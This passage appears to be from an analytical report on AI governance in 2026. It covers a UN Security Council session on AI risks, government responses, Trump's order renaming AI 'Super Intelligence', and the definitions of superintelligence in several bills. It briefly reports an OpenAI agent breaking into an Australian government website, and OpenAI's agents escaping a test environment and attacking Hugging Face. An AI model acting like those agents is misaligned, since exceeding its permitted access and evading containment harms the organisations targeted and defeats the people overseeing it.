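Altman was closer to Bengio on this point than most of the coverage suggests. He told the Council that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race in which nobody could slow down, and that they had slowed on their own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but insisted that the risks were bigger than any one company. All three accept that a company can slow down, but they differ over what happens next. A company that slows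 alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, and that fear can keep every company moving even if all of them would prefer to stop. Bengio is right that this is a set of choices, but one company can't make the others' choices for them. A licensing requirement can bind all the competitors at the same time, at least within one country.

The same problem arises between countries, but there "race" means something different. Bengio was talking mainly about companies. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. An official who sees AI as a contest between nations will take advice to slow the race as advice to lose it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio acknowledged that trust between nations was fragile but said the race threatened all of them.

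### How governments answered

Trump set the American position before the session began. He said he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and would encourage the technology and have the Justice Department watch it closely, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He also praised AI as "superintelligence", and a week later he ordered his government to call it by that name.

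Kratsios repeated the refusal in the Council. He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global structure, and that countries should share best practices and build up their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. That is a fair warning against hasty rules, but Bengio could have said the same, since he complained that the companies have no convincing technical solution to the dangers they admit. Kratsios's tone had softened a little. At the Council's AI debate a year earlier, he had called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In his reported 2026 remarks, he treated loss of control as a worry that did not justify new rules.

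China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to be free to choose their own AI and to promote open-source models, which have won Chinese companies many of their users abroad. China sounded much more receptive to the briefers' requests than the United States did, but Fu's reported remarks include no commitment to verification, which would mean letting foreigners examine Chinese models.

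The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wanted AI to be regulated internationally, as with the atom. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, gave the clearest sign that a government had understood the company heads' message. He told the Council they were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham repeated that commitment in November.

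The press accounts mention no resolution or joint statement from the session. A binding resolution was never likely, because the United States can veto any substantive resolution and had just rejected the idea. Notification was the request with the best prospects. American and Chinese officials had been discussing how to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and two days after the session the United States announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for this, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Those talks were under way before Amodei spoke, so the agreement can't be credited to him.

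The case for notification was also the easiest to see that day, because as the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Reuters dates the break-in to June and Asharq Al-Awsat to 18 July. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, nearly eight weeks after the later date, and Albanese criticised the delay. A duty to notify would help only if companies knew what their agents had done, so governments would also have to require monitoring.

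### What had changed since 2023

Britain chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said AI would alter every aspect of human life and could help with climate change and boost economies, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people.

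China's position has changed little since then, apart from a stronger emphasis on open models. The US position has changed more. The United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on the subject in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025), but by 2026 it was the main opponent of any collective action.

The evidence has changed even more. In 2023, speakers who warned about loss of control, including through the metaphor of a runaway horse, were asking diplomats to imagine it. Warnings of extreme danger were also familiar before 2026. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that speakers at the Council's September 2025 debate said misuse or weaponisation of AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2026 the Council could question a victim and the company responsible. Members still disagreed despite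 the better evidence, which suggests that they disagree more about who should have power over AI than about whether it can misbehave.

### Whether the companies were asking for limits on themselves

Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A more serious suspicion is that company heads call for rules so that they can write them. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or want to shape the rules as governments draft them. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) notes that Altman and Amodei have both called for slower development while continuing to advance their own models.

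Both men asked for limits on themselves, but some of their requests would constrain them more than others. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would barely affect a respectable company, since it has no wish to sell to terrorists. Common testing standards would be a greater burden, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have teams that test models, and a smaller competitor would have to hire one. Notification would hurt, as the Australian case shows, because it forces a company to publicise its own failures quickly. Licensing would constrain them most, since a government could refuse a licence, but that request came from Bengio.

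The reply is weaker in Altman's case, because he proposed licences to Congress in 2023 but asked it in June 2026 to reject any requirement that models be approved before release. Company heads also risk little by calling for international standards that the Council's most powerful member has already rejected. Amodei is more consistent, since he has asked for mandatory testing both internationally and in the United States, where lawmakers could impose it.

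Altman's claim that OpenAI had slowed down before is true of at least one occasion. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it shows that OpenAI can respond to an embarrassment, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if only its own staff knew of the problem. Bengio has no model to sell, and his account of the summer rests on incidents that outside experts have examined, so a government could ignore everything the company heads said and still have reason to act.

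### Hinton's private warning

Geoffrey Hinton warned members of Congress the same month, at a closed-door briefing. He estimated that about a year was left to act.

That number is more useful to a busy legislator than anything in the speeches in New York, but also easier to misunderstand. Having a year left to act could mean that AI systems will be doing most AI research by then, or that laws take so long to pass and enforce that work on them has to start now. It doesn't mean that disaster will strike within a year. The warning about an intelligence explosion that Hinton co-signed on 28 September is much more tentative about dates. A member who heard his estimate, and then read that Amodei expects a country of geniuses within a year or two, could easily think that both experts were making the same prediction, although Hinton was giving governments a deadline and Amodei was forecasting AI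 progress.

A private session suits this kind of estimate because the speaker can give a personal judgement without it being reported an hour later. Privacy may also help to change minds. Nothing Bengio said at the Council was going to persuade Kratsios, who came with a position his president had announced the day before, but a member of Congress with no settled view might be persuaded in private.

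A private estimate is as hard to check as the Mythos demonstration was. If September 2027 passes uneventfully, nobody who wasn't in the room will be able to say whether Hinton was wrong or had meant something else. Altman, however, told the Security Council on the record that his company can slow down and would do so again. Any legislator can quote that statement to him the next time he says that competition leaves OpenAI no choice.

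## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the bills that would ban superintelligence

Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States should stop calling the technology artificial intelligence, and Michael Kratsios followed Trump's lead the next day when he spoke of "superintelligence" in the Security Council. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the executive branch's names for all AI, including software that sorts email. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the sense that researchers use, which is AI far more capable than people. Officials who hear the term in a briefing can't tell the two meanings apart by sound, since the terms differ only slightly in writing.

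### What the order requires

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full order, and the first section gives Trump's reasons for the new name. He argues that today's technology far exceeds what American scientists had in mind when they named the field seventy years ago. The best systems, he says, do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, because they "amplify human ingenuity" and let people do things that were previously impossible. He intends the new name to capture this promise.

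That passage praises what people can do with machines, but it doesn't claim that the machines are smarter than people. A microscope also lets people do things that were previously impossible. Someone who knows the research term could easily misread the order as an official finding that AI has surpassed human minds.

The second section requires agencies to use the new terms in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Statutes keep the old wording, since a president can't amend them. Agencies also don't have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. Trump's June order on frontier models therefore still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and anyone searching federal documents now needs to search for both terms. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts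 "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) warns companies that a document with no mention of "artificial intelligence" may be using the new term.

Under the order's first section, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order doesn't explain what counts as acknowledging a word or which settings are applicable. An agency could take this as a reason to avoid phrases such as "formerly known as AI" or, less plausibly, to ignore a letter that uses the old name. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, and to consider keeping the old term when they cite a statute. It also notes that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalty or enforcement provision.

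The third section gives an interim definition of "Super Intelligence" that covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that is a machine-based system that works towards goals set by people and predicts, recommends or decides things that affect a real or virtual environment. The system has to perceive its environment, turn what it perceives into models through automated analysis, and use those models to work out options, but it doesn't have to do any of this well.

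The order's first section justifies the name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but the order applies the name to all AI, including programs that recommend films. That argument would support a new name only for a few very capable models.

### What Trump has said beyond the order

Trump has disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he told an AI summit in Washington that the technology was genius and deserved another name. On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, according to the timeline in IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later, at the UN, he announced the name "Super Intelligence", which had not been among the options.

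Trump objects that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he said on the morning of the signing, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." He is talking about how voters hear the word, and for many people it does suggest an inferior substitute. In the field, "artificial" has only ever meant that people made the thing, as in "artificial satellite", and it implies nothing about power.

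Any of the three names the president put to his followers would have avoided a clash with the research term. Six days before he signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, that he was renaming AI with an existing technical term.

Trump's later statements went much further than the order's text. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", and called the new one "highly accepted". On 28 November he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial" on her programme. He added that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory because "Like me, he likes ACCURACY in language!" Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes both posts.

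| Who | What the order requires | What Trump has said |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Use the new terms in new official documents, as far as the law permits | The same |
| Companies | Nothing | The SEC will soon make the term mandatory, for whom he did not specify |
| Journalists and the public | Nothing | Anyone who uses the old term is "THE ENEMY" |
| Penalty | None | None named |

The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so it has some power over what they tell investors, but no obvious power over what other people, such as television hosts, call AI. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, sets out the SEC's options. It could define the term and treat similar ones as misleading. Its staff could issue guidance, look for the old name in companies' filings and ask those that used it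 to explain why. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and a company could challenge it in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

Such a rule would also fit poorly with part of the SEC's job, which is to stop companies from misleading investors. A company that describes its sales-forecasting software to investors as "super intelligence" makes the software sound far more impressive than one that calls it AI. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for false claims about how they used AI.

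By 29 November the SEC had announced no formal change. On 3 December its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the responsible use of "Super Intelligence" in financial reporting, as Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports. The order already requires the executive branch to use the term, so its appearance in the statement's title is weak evidence that companies will have to use it too. The second half of the title, "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", suggests continuity.

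### The deadline for a legal definition

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation with a permanent definition of "Super Intelligence". The definition must reflect the capabilities that the first section describes. Kratsios must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, and list the other statutes that would need new wording.

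By early December nobody seems to have published a proposal or confirmed that Kratsios had sent one. He may still have met the deadline, since the order doesn't require him or Trump to make the text public. Only Congress can change the statute, but the order sends the proposal to the president, who can keep it for as long as he likes. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reported instead that the proposal would go to Congress.

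If Kratsios keeps the definition's current scope, it won't meet the order's requirement to reflect frontier capabilities. If he limits it to the most capable systems, "Super Intelligence" would come closer to the research term, but agencies would have no permitted name for the rest of AI. If the narrower definition replaced the existing one, laws that rely on the existing one might also stop covering ordinary products.

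Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the proposal will build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. The speech covered economic growth, scientific discovery, competitiveness and the dangers of new international bodies. These are reasons to favour a technology, and would do little to help a drafter decide which software the definition should cover.

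### How agencies took up the name

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for AI, notified users that it was updating its communications to say "super intelligence". On 9 November, the SEC held a roundtable about machine-understandable data "in the age of super intelligence" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). The Commerce Department used the name in a notice about an export programme on 27 November.

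The Food and Drug Administration began using the terms on 16 November and clarified that the order creates no new obligations for people who submit information to the agency. Without that clarification, a company seeking approval for a device that reads X-rays could have wondered whether it now had to meet a "super intelligence" standard.

The most detailed account of an agency carrying out the order comes from NASA. An internal plan, which Space.com obtained for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, sets out four phases of changes to websites, job titles and computer systems. The phases run from 9 October to 23 December, according to UA.News' *NASA replaces AI with superintelligence under Trump order* (2026). One phase moves Ask Sage, an AI platform that federal agencies use, to a new address. The plan calls this "a breaking change", which in software means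 that programs relying on the old address may stop working.

NASA also bans transitional phrases such as "previously known as AI", presumably because it interprets the order's rejection of the old term as ruling them out. The ban removes the easiest way to tell readers that only the name has changed. Staff may still write "machine learning", "large language model" and "chatbot", which are more informative than either official name. A scientist can use them to describe nearly any system without taking part in the argument over the name.

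The administration has not always used the new term. The order's official page, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), has appeared under a menu with links to "AI.Gov" and "Lead the World in AI". On the day of the signing, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told reporters it was important to lead "in AI". Five days later, Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

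### Companies, California and China

On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is a voluntary commitment to monitor models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Despite its title, the Accord uses the industry's older term when it extends these steps to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". That was sensible, because under the order's definition any shop with a chatbot on its website deploys Super Intelligence.

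Companies that signed alongside the president may not change their own vocabulary. In the remarks DNA India quotes from that day, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "the technology" and Dario Amodei of winning "safely", and neither used a name for it. At a later White House event, Elon Musk said "AI" and then corrected himself to the new term. The Straits Times considers it unclear how far others in the industry will follow.

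California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day with his own order, which Hindustan Times reprints in *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. It requires state agencies to keep saying "Artificial Intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. Newsom accuses the federal government of a "craven failure" to deal with the risks and writes that renaming AI can't hide that failure from a person of normal intelligence. His own order is open to a similar complaint, since it regulates only a name. He told reporters that California had to do much more, and left open the possibility of recalling the legislature for a special session.

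A company that reports to both governments now has to use different terms for the same product. According to the analysis on Mondaq, this problem is likely to widen as federal wording moves away from that of state laws, international technical standards and companies' own compliance rules.

The difference also affects diplomacy. Washington calls its new talks with China on AI the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This does little harm while the two countries are only talking, since each can use its own name in press releases, but it would matter more if they tried to write an agreement. A promise to restrict "Super Intelligence" would apply to all AI under the American definition, but in the research sense it would apply to machines that neither country has clearly built. The negotiators would have to define the term in the text, and readers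 could not tell from the agreement's title what the two countries had promised.

### What the bills mean by superintelligence

Two bills in Congress, S. 5493 from Senator Bernie Sanders and H.R. 10538 from Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. Both bills use the word as AI researchers do.

The order doesn't change the legal effect of either bill. Its interim definition applies "except where otherwise provided by law", so if Congress passed a ban with its own definition, a court would use the ban's definition. But the order does affect how the bills sound to people who never read the definitions.

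Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a year before the order. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, a milder measure than a ban. Developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation.

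The Act defines two kinds of AI, one for each of its two functions. The testing requirement applies to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would need about 290 days to do that many. The Act separately defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. This definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three conditions.

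The second condition is much weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a system that only equals people can satisfy it. On that point Hawley and Blumenthal describe something close to AGI. Their third condition is about danger. The British superintelligence bill takes a similar approach, defining the banned systems by the damage they could do to the state.

A computing threshold is easier to check than any of these definitions, because a developer knows how much computing power it used and an inspector can check the records. But it doesn't measure what a system can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a very capable model could eventually fall below the threshold. The minimum penalty of $365 million a year may also be too small to deter the largest companies, since the partners in Stargate were prepared to promise $100 billion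 for data centres.

### Three systems under four tests

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to a spam filter, a leading chatbot from 2026, and a hypothetical system that far outperforms every human at virtually all mental work.

A modern spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence". It is a machine-based system that predicts whether each message is junk, and its owner has set the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It also learns a model from earlier messages, as the statute requires. A filter that only checks the sender against a list someone typed in probably doesn't count, because it never builds a model.

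A leading chatbot also counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order. It isn't superintelligent in the research sense, because models such as GPT-6 Astra beat most people at some things but still fail at a lot of ordinary office work. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, but training a leading model has very probably taken more than 10^26 operations, so the model would need testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal Act.

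It is harder to say whether the same chatbot would be "artificial superintelligence" under that Act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over five days in July after escaping from a test environment, so a lawyer could argue that such models already work autonomously for long periods and get around human control. But escaping from a test environment isn't quite the same as modifying oneself. There is also no agreed test for the condition about matching people at most mental tasks, and most attempts to decide whether Astra is AGI failed for the same reason.

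The hypothetical system is superintelligent in the research sense. To count as superintelligent under the Hawley–Blumenthal Act, it would also have to act autonomously and potentially be able to change itself, or be easy to modify so that it could do these things. A system that only answered questions might not meet this definition on a strict reading, but connecting it to tools would probably be easy. The testing requirement depends only on computing power, so the system could be the most capable AI in the world and still be exempt if it had been trained with unusual efficiency.

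| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order | Superintelligence in the research sense, as in S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | "Artificial superintelligence" under Hawley–Blumenthal | Must be tested under Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leading chatbot of 2026 | Yes | No | Arguable | Very probably |
| System that far outperforms all humans | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if its training used more than 10^26 operations |

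The order calls all three "Super Intelligence". The old name, "artificial intelligence", also covered everything from spam filters to machines that don't exist, so the order didn't remove a distinction from federal law. The drawback is that the official word for all three is now the usual word for the system in the last row.

### The case for the new name and the case against

In a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the White House argues that "Artificial Intelligence" implies a mere imitation of human thought, while the new name conveys what today's systems can do. The argument has some merit. The field's founders chose the old name for a research proposal in 1955, when no computer could hold a conversation, and an official who still thinks of AI as a clumsy imitation will underestimate it. Names also don't have to be literally accurate to be useful, and people could get used to this one.

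The political aim is to make AI more popular. Hindustan Times links the new name to public anger about electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that is the aim, "Super Intelligence" was an odd choice, because in Leo Gao's polling Americans overwhelmingly thought that building superintelligent AI was a bad idea.

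Trump seems to have noticed that the name can also frighten people. At a rally in Arizona in mid-October, he said that the technology needed watching because it could become "too super", according to the Kazakh newspaper Kazpravda. ControlAI tells British parliamentarians something similar.

Most of the public criticism in November concerned free speech. Brit Hume, a political analyst at Fox News, argued that Americans should be free to choose their own words. The Reason journalist Billy Binion saw little difference between the president's demand and progressive language policing, which conservatives usually dislike. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* collects several such objections. These objections apply to a mandate for private speakers, which doesn't exist. They have much less force against the order, because a government can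 decide what its own departments call things.

A more serious objection to the order is that it could weaken a warning. Scientists and campaigners use "superintelligence" to warn about a machine that nobody may be able to control. If officials hear the word every day in connection with passport renewals, it will stop sounding like a warning. This could realistically happen through America.gov, the government's new website for public services, which Trump unveiled on the day of the order. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok help to answer people's questions about federal services on the site, and the White House describes it with the new term. People who have used "Super Intelligence" to find a form may reasonably wonder why 22 researchers are worried about it.

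The order could also make a ban sound absurd. An opponent of the Sanders bill could say that it would "ban super intelligence" and then, using the federal definition, claim that people would lose spam filters, medical scanners and weather forecasts. This would be false under the bill's text, but few voters read bills. Supporters could guard against the tactic by describing the system they want to ban whenever they name it, though this would take up more time in a short interview.

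The new name also reverses the order of the terms. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI beyond AGI, but in federal usage AGI is now one unusually advanced type of "Super Intelligence", alongside many simpler ones. Congress has required the Pentagon to plan for AGI through its Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Under the official terminology, a member of that committee could correctly tell a general that "Super Intelligence" is already in use but AGI may be years away, which would make no sense to anyone who learned the terms from the research literature.

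Musk has used both meanings. He accepted the official "SI" at the White House, and in November, after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, he declared that superintelligence had arrived. He was then making a bold claim about what machines can do, since superintelligence in the order's sense would have existed for decades.

### Whether the name has misled anyone

Since the order, nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment on how people understand "Super Intelligence". The most direct warning comes from NASA employees, who told Space.com that the term could confuse scientists and the public. They know their audience, but they didn't describe anyone who had already been confused.

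There is better evidence that the press, especially abroad, is merging the two terms. UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet, writes the government's term as one lower-case word, so in its headline NASA "replaces AI with superintelligence". Someone who saw only the headline could think that the agency had installed a new kind of machine, although the article explains both the order and the older meaning. Kazpravda's headline uses *sverkhintellekt*, the ordinary Russian word for superintelligence in the research sense. In English, a space and two capitals can distinguish the government's term from the older one, but translators often drop both.

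Some of the confusion is about who has to use the name. The Democratic strategist Mike Nellis took Trump's November post as a threat to make everybody say it, though the post didn't specify who would have to. That mistake is easy to make because Trump calls people who use the old term the enemy, even though his order doesn't require them to do anything.

The day after Trump's complaint, Bream told a Republican senator on her programme that "whether you want to call it AI, super intelligence, whatever it is," the questions were still the same. The new name had not confused her, but she had spent a weekend at the centre of the dispute, so her answer is a poor guide to how a county official would read a federal letter offering help with "SI".

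Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect the new name to cause misunderstandings. Langer and colleagues found that people judged the same software differently when its label changed, and "Super Intelligence" is a much stronger label than any they tested. However, their participants had not spent months hearing a president insist on one of the terms. Some Americans may think the new name describes what AI can do, while others may dismiss it as a slogan, and a national average of their views would hide this difference.
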